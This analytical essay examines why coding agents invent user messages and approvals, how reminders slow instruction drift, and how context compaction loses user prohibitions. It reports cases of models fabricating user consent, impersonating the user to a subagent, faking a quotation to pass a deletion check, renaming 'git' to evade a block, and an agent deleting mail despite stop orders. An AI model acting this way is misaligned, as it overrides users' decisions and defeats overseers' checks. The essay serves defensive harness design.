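Faults like these are hard for users to find, and sometimes for the harness's own developers. Anthropic describes a separate bug that kept removing Claude's earlier reasoning from the context. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, which all look like weaknesses of the model. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews as well as software tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. A developer who looks for a harness fault and finds none therefore can't rule one out.

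### Messages the model writes itself

Cursor's staff found a second bug, in the model's output. Cursor marks the user's text with tags made of ordinary characters, and the model sometimes reproduced those tags in its reply. Cursor did not escape them (convert them into a form that software can't mistake for real tags), so the result could look like a genuine user message. Staff said the two bugs together created the loop that used up RYSH233's quota. They later reported that false continuations had become much less common, but that they were still tracking the invented messages.

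A model can write a user message without producing the end-of-turn token that would halt it, because the word "Human:" and Cursor's tags are ordinary text. The model can write them, invent a request and respond to it within a single reply. Young's cases fit this pattern, though confirming this would require a raw log.

Better evidence comes from a developer that can inspect the full records. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes what the company found when it monitored internal use. In one instance, Mythos 5 fabricated a user message confirming an update to an experiment, then made the update. People who tried the model before release also reported rare cases in which it hallucinated that a user had requested or approved a potentially risky action.

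Some cases seem to require both a prompt from the harness and an error by the model. Janus's agent had asked a question and was waiting for an answer when its background commands finished. A commenter on Young's post describes almost the same sequence with Opus 4.6. The main agent asked whether to commit its work, a notice arrived that another agent had completed an experiment, and the main agent then wrote "Yes, please commit" along with an instruction to change a default setting. The user interrupted it before it changed anything.

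The notice probably makes the harness call the model again before the user has replied. The model then has to write something, and the most predictable text after a yes-or-no question is an answer. Janus's earlier replies to the agent, a string of messages like "Continue" and "Yes please", made that answer especially predictable. Dwyer also suspected in January that the problem was related to subagents.

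Consistent with this account, Anthropic later changed Claude Code's notifications about background tasks to state explicitly that no human input has occurred, so that the agent does not act on fabricated approvals in its transcript. But notifications may not explain every case. Dwyer's agent dismissed the typos straight after listing them, and nothing in Dwyer's description suggests that a background task had just finished.

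There is much less evidence that models misread correct labels in these incidents. It consists mainly of agents' own statements, such as the reply to Dwyer, which are unreliable. When told that the user had not typed the approval, the commenter's agent immediately agreed that the message only "appeared as if it came from you", which could describe either a false label or a misread one. Tests of turn attribution make misreading plausible, because many models do poorly when asked who wrote a message, but none of these reports includes a log showing a correct label followed by a wrong attribution.

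### False permission without confusion

A model can also invent a user's consent while correctly distinguishing the user's messages from others. The September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a subagent that refused to do a code review without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 reasoned that a message from a peer isn't consent, but that an instruction in the first user message of a new session might count as the user's. It then tried to start another subagent, opening its message by posing as the user, by name. It also claimed in the message that the user had written the review, when the user had only typed "post". A safety check blocked the command.

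The subagent would have received these words under the user tag, where a harness normally puts a subagent's instructions. It would have read the label correctly, and the parent agent evidently understood how much authority the label carried, so training models to recognise roles more accurately would not prevent this.

In another case from the same monitoring, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval. Fable 5.1 got past the check by quoting the user as saying "Bypass limit for deletes please", which the user had never written. In a raw log, these words would appear inside a tool call, not as a user message. The model may have misremembered what the user said or made up the quotation to complete the task. According to Anthropic, readings of Mythos 5's internal activations indicate that it sometimes fabricated missing inputs knowingly, so Fable 5.1's false quotation was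 not necessarily a mistake.

Unauthorised actions also occur without an invented message. In one case, a Mythos 5 subagent cited its supervisor's instruction as approval to edit a running job, although both agents had noted that the human had told them not to. The subagent correctly identified who had given each instruction, so its error was about whose instruction took priority.

A commenter on Young's post worries that invented permission could let a model reconcile obedience with cheating. For example, an agent facing a failing test could invent a user message that says skipping it is fine. The invented messages in the system cards were convenient in this way, and so was the one in Dwyer's case, which spared the agent from fixing five typos. But Young's agents also invented instructions that seem to have gained them nothing, and approval is the most likely answer to "Shall I commit?" whether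 or not the agent benefits.

### How often it happens

Anthropic's monitoring provides the closest thing to a measured rate. The June card classes the invented confirmation as a potentially security-relevant fabrication, a category that made up less than 0.01% of the completions (single model responses) Anthropic monitored. The category also includes other inventions, such as a made-up checksum for a software package, so the rate of detected invented user messages must be lower.

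The chance of at least one fabrication grows with the length of a run. If each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of containing one, about 10% of runs of 1,000 completions would contain at least one. The share of runs with an invented user message would be lower by an unknown factor, unless the monitoring missed many of these messages.

The September card found similar behaviour in Fable 5.1. In one instance, the agent had to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had invented, had said "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Anthropic lists this among erratic behaviours seen in fewer than 0.001% of completions.

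In Anthropic's simulated tests, Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier models. The score combines invented user messages with invented files and tool results, so it does not show how much each type declined. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests have limited coverage of very long runs. OpenAI appears to have published no comparable rate for its agents.

Public reports cannot fill the gap, because people notice and share only some of the cases. Dwyer saw the problem several times in one day and then not again for months, and suspects that people notice it only when an agent gives itself permission to do something bad. Users may not mention an invented "yes" that matches what they were about to say. Dwyer had also switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, so the invented order to deploy led directly to a published article. After the second post reached the top of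 the website Hacker News, other people had a reason to look for similar cases and a place to report them.

People have less reason to publish cases in which an agent attributes messages correctly. *Claude Code transcript*, a record of a programming session on Willison's website, happens to include one. An automatic check had inserted a message asking the agent to push its latest changes to a shared server. The agent reasoned that the user had not explicitly approved this and told the user that it was still waiting. The situation closely resembles the one in which Janus's agent approved its own commit.

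Most of the detailed reports also involve Claude models. This could mean that Claude is more prone to the problem, or that many people use it for long programming sessions. Dwyer alternated between three coding agents but usually chose Claude Code first. The reports show that the failure occurs, but they can't be used to rank models.

### The link with long sessions

Dwyer relays an impression from readers that cases cluster in the "Dumb Zone", as a conversation approaches the limit of its context window. The individual reports contain little that could confirm it:

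| Case | Tool and model | What came just before | Reported length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwyer, typos | Claude Code, model not named | A list of typos | None |
| Janus, commit | Claude Code, probably Opus 4.6 | A question, then finished background commands | None |
| Young, monitoring | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | A routine check in a loop | None |
| RYSH233, choice of B | Cursor, Opus 4.7 | A choice of three options | None |
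| Second Cursor report | Cursor, Opus 4.7 | A completed reply | 74–75% of the window |

Cursor's staff attributed the only case with a figure to their own software. They said the faulty component triggers more often in long sessions. They also said the bug is tied to the state of a particular conversation, and advised users to start a new chat. So invented messages can become more common as a session grows even if the model gets no worse at distinguishing roles.

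Young's monitoring loops may have produced long contexts, but they also gave the agent many chances to make mistakes with no human present. Long sessions could therefore have more incidents even if the risk at each step is no higher than in short ones.

A developer with access to logs could correct for this by sorting model responses according to how full the context was, and calculating a rate for each band:

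rate = responses with an invented user message / all responses in the band

Suppose contexts less than half full produced 50 incidents in a million responses, and contexts more than three-quarters full produced 15 in 100,000. Most incidents would come from the emptier contexts, but the rate would be three times as high in the fuller ones. No developer seems to have published such figures. To link a rising rate to role confusion, a developer would also have to exclude messages that the harness inserted and compare contexts with similar numbers of background notifications.

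In a related failure, Claude Code invented the contents of a tool result rather than a message from the user. *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, by therealjhuber, describes a repeatedly compacted session in which the agent falsely reported that malicious instructions had appeared in a file, retracted the claim, and then repeated it fourteen minutes after first writing it. therealjhuber saw errors rise as the session grew, but had also switched from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 a day or two earlier, and some of the tools were returning unreliable output that night, so any of these could have contributed.

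### Approval held by the program

A harness can make an invented approval harmless, even if the model treats it as real, by keeping approvals as program state outside the context rather than only as text within it.

Suppose the file-management agent is about to delete the 2023 backups. If approval is only text in its context, the agent searches that context for permission and calls the deletion tool if it identifies anything as permission. Its own note reading "approved, go ahead" or a line in a log can be enough, so the safety of the backups depends on the model correctly identifying which role each piece of text came from.

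If the harness stores approval as a state, the agent's request to delete the backups creates a record with the exact command and the status "pending". The harness runs the command only after the user changes the status to "approved" through an action such as pressing a button. Nothing the agent writes, under any label, changes the record, so although the agent may still be confused about what the user said, it can't use this command to delete the backups without the user's approval.

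Claude Code's first fix, a notification stating that no human has responded, still relies on the model to read the statement and give it enough weight. The second fix, barring scheduled tasks from approving actions, works however the model interprets its input. As the earlier fault shows, a stored approval can also be wrong if the program mistakes an automatic message for a keystroke. But programmers can find and correct that kind of fault and test the correction, whereas they can only make a model's misreading less likely.

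The check that accepted Fable 5.1's false quotation had a different weakness. It required the user's explicit approval but let the model supply the evidence. A sound check would have looked for the approval in the program's own record of user input. The approval also has to cover one specific action. Otherwise, an agent could use a "yes" to deleting a temporary folder as permission to delete the backups.

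The check must also apply to every route to the action. Anthropic's monitoring detected Mythos 5 getting around a block on commands such as "git", a tool for managing versions of code, by storing the word under another name and using that name instead. In very rare cases, Fable 5.1 created scripts to launch other agents with their permission checks disabled. A harness can prevent such workarounds by controlling access to the files themselves, so that no command can delete the backups without an approved record.

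People turn permission prompts off partly because approving every action is tiresome. Auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, is a compromise in which a separate classifier blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, and it stopped the false instruction to the subagent. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (2026) explains that auto mode also blocks several git commands that destroy unsaved work unless the user has asked to discard that work. To apply such a rule, the program has to determine what the user asked for. If it relied on the same mislabelled transcript as the agent, an invented request could mislead both, so it should take the user's words from the record of real input.

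None of this helps when an invented message leads to an action that needs no approval. Dwyer's agent could abandon the flight search and Young's agents could change how they monitored a training run without running any command that a permission check would normally stop.

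## Repeating instructions during a conversation

Re-grounding means repeating an instruction or goal during a conversation so that it also appears in recent text. In trials, reminders slow drift, but much of the benefit can disappear within a few messages. The trials measured only how well models kept to an instruction or character, so they don't show whether reminders help a model keep track of who said what.

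### Which role a reminder goes in

A harness must assign each reminder a role. If it repeats the system prompt in a second system message, the copy formally has system authority, but the model may not treat it as system text. Ye and colleagues' probes barely registered a correctly tagged system prompt as system text when it began 100 tokens into the context. Putting the copy in a user message avoids this problem but gives it less authority than the original.

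Adding a short reminder to each user message suits a rule that came from the user, such as "Do not delete anything until I approve," because the user label correctly identifies the rule's source, even though the user typed it only once. If the user later lifts the rule, a harness that keeps adding it would formally reimpose it, since under OpenAI's *Model Spec* a later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level.

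An agent can also remind itself by rewriting its plan as it works. OpenAI's *Prompting*, part of the Codex documentation, suggests asking the agent to propose a plan when a task is hard to split up. An updated plan brings the goal close to the end of the context, but it's the assistant's own text, which Bolin ranks last in priority for Codex. Each update is also a paraphrase, so "wait for approval" could become "approval step" in one version and "approved" in the next. No published trial seems to have tested whether rewriting plans reduces drift.

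### How Codex injects a goal

Codex gained a /goal command in April 2026. Willison (2026) explains in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that the agent keeps looping until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. Willison thinks the feature works mainly through prompts that the harness adds at the end of a turn.

*OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, 60ke's reading of the source code, includes the text of these prompts. The harness stores the user's objective in a database. If a turn ends while the goal is active and no user input is waiting, the harness starts another turn with a hidden message in the user role, enclosed in "goal_context" tags. The message repeats the objective, gives the number of tokens left, and includes an instruction not to replace the goal with an easier one. It also describes the objective as user-provided data that the model should not treat as "higher-priority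 instructions".

Codex's developers chose the user role for a similar kind of message, which a script can send to keep the agent working when it is about to stop. According to OpenAI's *use a user message > developer message for prompt continuation*, these used to be hidden developer messages, and the change was meant to match how the models were trained to handle successive turns. The change also means that text from a script now carries the user's label.

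luna-shi emphasises in *Codex Source Dive (II)* that the continuation message for /goal comes from the harness and is not a new request from the user. But the message has the role tag "user", so the model can distinguish it from a user request only by the goal_context tags and the wording.

Suppose the file-management agent asks whether it may delete the backups and ends its turn. If a goal is active, the next message it receives begins "Continue working toward the active thread goal." If a person typed "Continue" at that point, it would probably mean yes, so the agent has to recognise that this message doesn't answer its question. The message also includes an instruction not to report being blocked until the same obstacle has come up in at least three consecutive turns.

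As a safeguard, according to luna-shi, the Codex harness suppresses the next continuation turn if the current one produces no counted activity, such as a tool call, so an agent that only replied that it was still waiting would stop there. Codex also avoids repeating an outdated objective. When the user edits the goal, it sends the model a separate message saying that the new version replaces the old one.

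### A trial of timing and content

In September 2026, Leins and colleagues published a trial of reminders for the simulated students with ADHD. It covered 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, 25 for every combination of six conditions, two symptom levels and four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B).

Two kinds of reminder had fixed wording. One repeated the full persona, and the other was a two-sentence note telling the model to remember the persona in its system prompt. The harness sent them either after messages 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its value in the first block of four messages.

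The researchers also tested tailored corrections, which the harness sent only when it detected drift. A separate monitor model compared each of the 18 symptoms with its level in the first block, then wrote two to four sentences about what the student should express more or less.

Every reminder was a user message that began with "System:". The harness removed it after the model's next reply, and the simulated friend never saw it.

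| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full persona | Scheduled | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two-sentence note | Scheduled | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence note | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Tailored correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

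The last column covers the period after message 8, when reminders could first have an effect. Without reminders, the score fell by about 2.4 points per block in this period. All five kinds of intervention slowed the decline significantly, but none stopped it.

Waiting for drift before sending a reminder was not significantly better overall than sending reminders on a schedule (p = 0.77), even though it typically led to four or five fixed-wording reminders rather than three. Repeating the full persona worked better than repeating the short note, by 0.28 points per block (p = 0.008). The short note had no significant effect for students with moderate symptoms.

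The gains from fixed-wording reminders faded quickly. When the full persona was repeated on a schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points between blocks with a reminder in between and fell by 5.2 points between blocks without one. With the short note, it fell by 0.6 points with a reminder and 4.8 points without one. The intervals without a reminder include the steep drop at the start of each conversation, which was about 8 points in the control group. If the scheduled groups had the same initial drop, their scores fell by roughly 3 to 4 points in later intervals without a reminder, faster than the control group's average.

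A follow-up with five scheduled reminders instead of three also suggests that the effect is short-lived. Only the five-reminder schedule had a reminder just before the sixth block, where its average score was higher than the three-reminder schedule's by 4.6 points with the full persona and 3.4 points with the short note. Both schedules had a reminder just before the last block, where the gaps were only 0.3 and 1.3 points. Leins and colleagues ran the two schedules separately, so this comparison is less secure than the main one. The harness also deleted each reminder after one reply, and reminders that stay in the context might work for longer.

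The 87% figure for tailored corrections needs caution because the monitor used the same 18 symptoms as the judges, so its corrections could have prompted the model to mention whatever the judges were checking for. The corrections also combined recent context, symptom scores and newly written advice, and the trial can't show which of these helped. For the file-management agent, a tailored correction might be "You are about to delete the 2023 backups, which the user has not approved." To write that, the monitor would need information about who had approved what.

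### Drift as a level that reminders can lower

Dongre and colleagues, who saw drift level off, propose that reminders can lower the level at which it settles. Their model of the divergence D from GPT-4.1's predictions includes a term for reminders:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, η is bounded noise, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g is the straight line a + bD that they fitted to their data, divergence without reminders settles where the expected change is zero:

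D* = −a/b

When b is negative, a reminder effect of δ at every turn would lower this level by δ/|b|.

A single reminder has only a temporary effect in this model. One turn after the reminder reaches its full effect, a fraction 1 + b of the benefit remains, which is 4% for b = −0.96, one of the fitted values. So the force that stops drift from growing would also quickly undo the benefit of a reminder, unless the reminder stayed in the context and kept working.

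The paper also gives a formula for the maximum distance from D*, but the formula fails in the case meant to explain reminders. If the average effect of reminders exceeds the limit on the noise, the maximum eventually becomes negative, which is impossible for a distance.

In the customer role-plays, the tested models received reminders of their goals at turns 4 and 7. The table averages all turns, including those before the first reminder, so it may understate the reminders' effect. Another model gave the ratings, scoring from 1 to 5 how well the replies fitted the customer and the goal.

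| Model | Divergence without reminders | Divergence with reminders | Rating without reminders | Rating with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

For most models, divergence fell immediately after a reminder, though in some cases it later rose again.

The estimates of D* are weaker evidence that reminders lower the level at which divergence settles. With reminders, D* fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift. The figure of 17.6 is also doubtful because it comes with a b of −2.44, which means that any deviation from D* would reverse direction and grow by 44% every turn instead of settling. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reminders help for a while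 than that they establish a new level.

### Repeating an instruction after a lapse

Robinette and colleagues also added reminders to the test in which they inserted a single lapse. Whenever a checker found a violation, the next user message repeated the instruction.

Repeating the instructions raised Gemma 2 27B's compliance from 32% to 76% at 50 turns. At 10 turns, where compliance had fallen less, it rose only from 74% to 79%. Most of the gain at 50 turns came from style rules, where compliance rose from 2% to 88%. For the group of rules that mostly banned words or letters, it rose from 58% to 67%.

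Reminders of a ban can backfire because they often have to mention the forbidden thing. In one version, the user message also explained the error and supplied a corrected reply. At 10 turns, this reduced compliance by the smaller model, Gemma 7B, from 61% to 44% on a set of rules that were mostly bans. Robinette and colleagues think repeated exposure to the banned words taught the model that it could use them. No one has tested whether repeating "do not delete" could similarly make an agent more likely to delete something.

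Another remedy replaced the noncompliant reply with a corrected one without repeating the instruction. This raised Gemma 2 27B's compliance at 50 turns to only 40%, so removing the bad example helped much less than restating the rule. Imitation of bad replies therefore does not seem to fully explain the drift, unless the corrected replies were faulty.

In a separate test, however, whether the model's earlier replies obeyed the instruction generally mattered more than how often the instruction appeared. All four models did best when every user message contained the instruction and every earlier reply obeyed it.

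### Why a reminder might work

Repeating an instruction once helps much more when the original lost influence because the model attends more to recent text than when it was only diluted by a longer context. Suppose a 500-token instruction opens a 200,000-token context. If attention is uniform, adding a copy near the end only raises the instruction's total share of attention from 0.25% to 0.5%. If attention to a token is instead inversely proportional to its distance from the current position, the original gets about 0.02%, while a copy ending 100 tokens back gets about 14%.

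Regular repetition can also counter dilution. If a reminder of P tokens appears after every G tokens of other text, its share under uniform attention stays near P/(P + G), however long the conversation becomes. A 50-token reminder every 5,000 tokens would get about 1% of the attention and use about 2,000 tokens of a 200,000-token context. A 500-token system prompt would need to be repeated after every 1,500 tokens of other text to keep a 25% share, and the copies would fill a quarter of the context. Li and colleagues found that repetition can also lower exam scores. It might also make a model discuss the instruction, as extra attention did in Xiang's tests.

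Extra copies of the persona description can't explain the whole benefit, because the two-sentence note in the ADHD trial did not describe the persona. The note may have made the model attend to the system prompt again, which suggests the model could still use the description there but was not doing so. None of the trials compared reminders with equally long messages on unrelated topics, so part of the effect could come from the interruption itself.

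### Why attribution may not improve

A reminder does not change the hidden states of older messages. After rereading "Do not delete anything until I approve", the file-management agent may treat the rule as fully binding and still mistake its own note, "approved, go ahead", for the user's approval. The agent needs to know who wrote the approval to apply the rule correctly, and repeating the rule does not provide that information.

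A harness that keeps its own record of approvals could supply that information by adding "The user has not approved any deletion" to each reminder. This should help the agent behave correctly, but a correct answer about approval would no longer show that the agent can tell the messages apart, because it could have taken the answer from the reminder.

Reminders may create new attribution errors. The ones in the ADHD trial had a user tag but began with "System:", so a model would attribute them to the friend if it relied on the tag and to the system if it relied on the wording. Leins and colleagues scored only the students' symptoms, so it is unknown which source the models attributed them to. An agent that attributes automatic reminders to the user might wrongly infer that the user is present and watching its work. An agent that learns to dismiss them as automatic might also dismiss a real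 message with similar wording.

The conversations in these trials were also far shorter than a long agent run. The best interval between reminders is still unknown, because only the follow-up with three or five reminders compared schedules directly.

One experiment could address all of these gaps. Researchers could run the file-management agent to 5,000 and 150,000 tokens and vary how often it receives either the user's rule or a neutral notice of the same length. The words "approved, go ahead" would appear in a log line in some runs, in the agent's own notes in others, and in a real user message in the rest. In separate copies of each run, the researchers would ask the agent who gave the approval and who sent the last reminder. If reminders reduced unauthorised deletions but did not make the agent's answers more accurate, they would be strengthening the rule without restoring the agent's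 ability to tell who said what.

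## Summarising, trimming and restarting the context

A harness can shorten a long context by summarising old messages, deleting some of them, or starting again with a written handover. This leaves less text to distract the model from an early instruction, and it is necessary when a run outgrows the context window. But the role tags disappear along with the messages they marked, so shortening can destroy the record of who said what, even if the model reads every tag correctly.

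### How compaction works

Compaction starts when the token count reaches a threshold. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual threshold at 90% to 95% of the context window, but settings vary. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent, compacts at 50% and has a second trigger at 85%, according to Nous Research's *Context Compression and Caching*. For Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, the default is 150,000 tokens, according to AWS's *Compaction*.

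The harness then requests a summary. In OpenCode, the open-source coding agent that Salle and colleagues used, the request is a user message asking for what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next, and any "constraints, or preferences that should persist". The model doing the task usually writes the summary, though some harnesses use a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* suggests that developers write their own request if the default summary omits something important. Their request replaces the default, so they have to ask for the user's prohibitions again.

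Finally, the harness discards the history and builds a new context. In OpenCode, this contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Developers must choose a role for the summary. OpenAI's guidance on summarising describes a single artificial assistant message, and warns that "subtle constraints may vanish". A change to Codex, *feat: context compaction*, instead combined the summary with all the user's previous messages. OpenAI's server-side compaction produces an encrypted item that people can't read, so a user can't check whether it still contains a prohibition.

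Some tools keep part of the context word for word when they summarise the rest. Anthropic's *context window* explains that Claude Code re-reads up to five recently modified files after compaction. The tool also reloads the main CLAUDE.md file, where users keep standing instructions for a project, but it summarises the CLAUDE.md files in subfolders with everything else. *Compaction/Safeguard*, a change by rodrigouroz and jalehman, gave the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw an option to keep recent turns verbatim, though those turns seldom include an instruction from the first message.

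### Three sources in one summary

Suppose the file-management agent's context contains these statements when compaction starts:

| Who wrote it | Role tag | Words |
|---|---|---|
| The user | User | "Do not delete anything until I approve." |
| The author of a web page | Tool | "Backups more than a year old can be removed." |
| The agent | Assistant | "The 2023 backups are probably in the archive." |

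The agent might summarise them like this:

> Task: free up disk space. Old backups can be removed. The 2023 backups are in the archive. Next step: delete the 2023 backups, subject to approval.

The summary keeps part of each statement, but it drops the "probably" from the agent's guess, presents the web page's advice as an established fact, and doesn't specify whose approval the agent needs. No single role is right for all three statements. If the harness puts the summary in a user message, the web page's advice is labelled as the user's. If it uses an assistant message, the user's prohibition becomes the model's own note, which has no authority by itself under OpenAI's *Model Spec*.

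The summarising model could quote the user, name the web page and mark the guess as unchecked. That would preserve the sources, but in the model's own wording rather than in tags that software controls. If the model misattributed a statement, the error would stay in the summary.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a similar loss of uncertainty in practice, in cases where Claude Code's commands timed out and its summaries recorded the partial output as confirmed results. Later sessions inherited these results without rechecking them.

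### New messages under the user's name

A harness may also add its own messages after compaction. Hermes Agent's GitHub issue 2224, teknium1's *bug: post-compression file-read history injected as role=user*, describes a message meant to stop the agent from rereading files. The harness listed the files the agent had already read, added "Proceed with writing, editing, or responding," and tagged the whole message as user. teknium1 found such messages in seven logged sessions.

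In the example from the logs, the message came right after a tool had written a file, and the agent then ran some tests. It might have run them anyway, so the issue documents a false label but doesn't show that the label changed the agent's behaviour. The risk would be greater for the file-management agent if it were waiting for approval, because it could mistake "Proceed" for the user's consent. teknium1 recommended removing the message because the file-reading tool already protected against repeated reads.

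Keeping the user's real messages can also cause problems. In pull request 6692 for Codex, aibrahim-oai (2025) wrote that having several user messages "confuses the model" and described a check that compaction always leaves one user message, containing the task, and one summary. If the user gave the task in one message and a prohibition in another, the prohibition would then survive only if the summary included it.

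### The OpenClaw case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting mail without permission. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox and told it "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes the screenshots, which show the agent running commands to search for mail, with a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes, but the agent continued, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

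According to Yue, the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. This is plausible, but the compaction summary does not appear to be public, so the cause remains an inference. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue describes first deleting all the "be proactive" instructions Yue could find in the agent's files, and wonders whether some remained. TechCrunch could not independently verify the incident. Its article *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* suggests that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the test inbox.

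Losing the original instruction also can't explain why the agent didn't obey the later orders to stop. The harness may have held those orders back until the current commands finished, or the model may have read them and carried on.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tried to reproduce the failure. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b an inbox and nearly the same instruction, compacted its context at 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted mail in none of the 100 sessions before compaction, but did so in 30 of them afterwards. The rule remained in the summary in 25 sessions. From the published counts, the agent deleted mail in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary omitted the rule (37%).

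The agent never received "continue" with its full history, so the message itself may have caused some deletions. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in that message, agents still deleted mail in 13 sessions. The summaries could also change the task. In one session, a summary turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional mail and spam, which restoring the prohibition would not correct.

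### How often constraints survive

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints and put each at the start of 50 conversations or agent runs of about 100,000 tokens, in each of three settings. They then compacted the text and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each constraint was still present. On average, 17% of the constraints survived. Two methods that don't write summaries kept almost none. GPT-5.4-mini, which they tested on 220,000-token contexts, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting.

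Summaries of longer contexts kept fewer constraints. In one setting, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as the context grew to 100,000, although the summaries stayed about the same length. Constraints near the end of the context were generally kept more often than those at the start, perhaps because they were closer to the request for a summary. But Wang and colleagues built many of the long contexts by joining separate conversations, so the longer ones also covered more topics.

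Newer models can do much better. Salle and colleagues ran three of them on ProgramBench, in which an agent has to recreate a program. The task has three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation.

| Model | Average number of rules missing from a summary | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
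| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Summaries omitted rules even though the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints. Across the models, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65 in the thirtieth. Each summary draws on the previous one, and nothing restores a lost rule. However, part of the rise probably comes from a change in the mix of models between earlier and later summaries. At the lowest compaction threshold, the GPT models compacted three to six times as often as Opus 4.6, so they would account for most of the later summaries.

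In the runs where agents cheated, they began before the first compaction, so the rules lost in compaction can't explain why they started.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between users and coding agents. The first summary after the user's instructions preserved 81% of 269 constraints. It lost 6.2% of those describing what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. An agent can often recover constraints on what to build from the files it has written, but those files don't record an instruction such as "Do not delete anything until I approve."

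The gap between 17% and 81% doesn't reliably measure progress, because the two studies used different models, constraints and conversations. Both also counted a constraint as preserved if its content was in the summary, whether or not the summary included its source. An experimenter could test whether summaries preserve the source by moving a sentence from one role to another and checking whether they still show who wrote it.

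### What agents do after compaction

An agent can have all the facts it needs and still lose track of where it is in a task. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied this in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where an agent can look up information again after it drops out of context. They used the model MiniMax-M3 both to perform 147 tasks and to write the context summaries.

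They compared the agent's next action under different versions of its history. Let p(a) be the probability of action a with the full history, and q(a) its probability with an altered history. The difference between them is:

divergence = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two versions never lead to the same action. Min and colleagues estimated it from 24 sampled actions per version and corrected for sampling noise. In each altered version, a summary replaced the older history:

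| Treatment of the newer messages | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Kept word for word | 0.149 |
| Merged into the summary | 0.233 |
| Left out | 0.289 |

Merging the newer messages into the summary therefore preserved only about 40% of the benefit of keeping them word for word. A user's correction or a failed command should change what the agent does next, and summarising can weaken that effect. The experiment did not separate messages by role, so it doesn't show whether summarising weakened the effect of user messages more than that of tool results.

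Min and colleagues then let agents continue from 590 compaction points, either with the newer messages intact or with the updated summary. With the summary, the first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail or be blocked, and the agents repeated more of their earlier tool calls. Across whole tasks, compaction made success less consistent, so an agent might solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

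*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports the same loss of consistency with MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Most compactions caused a little extra work, but a few did severe damage. A single summary that turned a proposal into an approval could easily go unnoticed in an average score.

Min and colleagues found that dropping the oldest messages worked as well as summarising at three of the four context sizes they tested. At the smallest size, summarising had a success rate of 72.8%, compared with 42.2% for dropping messages. This result makes sense in AppWorld, where the agent can look up a missing fact, but it does not extend to a user's prohibition that exists only in the conversation.

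Task scores do not always show that loss. Salle and colleagues found that compacting at points from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens made little difference to the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though the models' summaries dropped rules. Saving the full history to a file before compaction did not improve scores either, and a prohibition saved there is useful only if the agent looks it up.

### Deleting old tool results

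A gentler method deletes old tool results and leaves the other messages alone, so the user's messages keep their exact words and tags. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that clears the oldest results first and replaces each with a placeholder. Salle and colleagues combined this kind of clearing with summaries and got scores close to those with summaries alone.

Deleting tool results can also help when an agent's record of failed attempts makes it more likely to give up, as Xia and colleagues found in a study of context rot in web search. They tested four open models on three sets of difficult questions. As the searches grew longer, the models increasingly gave up or gave answers they described as uncertain, well before their context windows were full. This was more common when the context contained many failed attempts. Telling GLM-4.7 to continue searching barely helped.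 On one benchmark, it reduced these failures only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

Changing the context worked better. The table shows average accuracy across the three benchmarks for two of the models:

| Context | Qwen3.5-397B | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4% | 51.8% |
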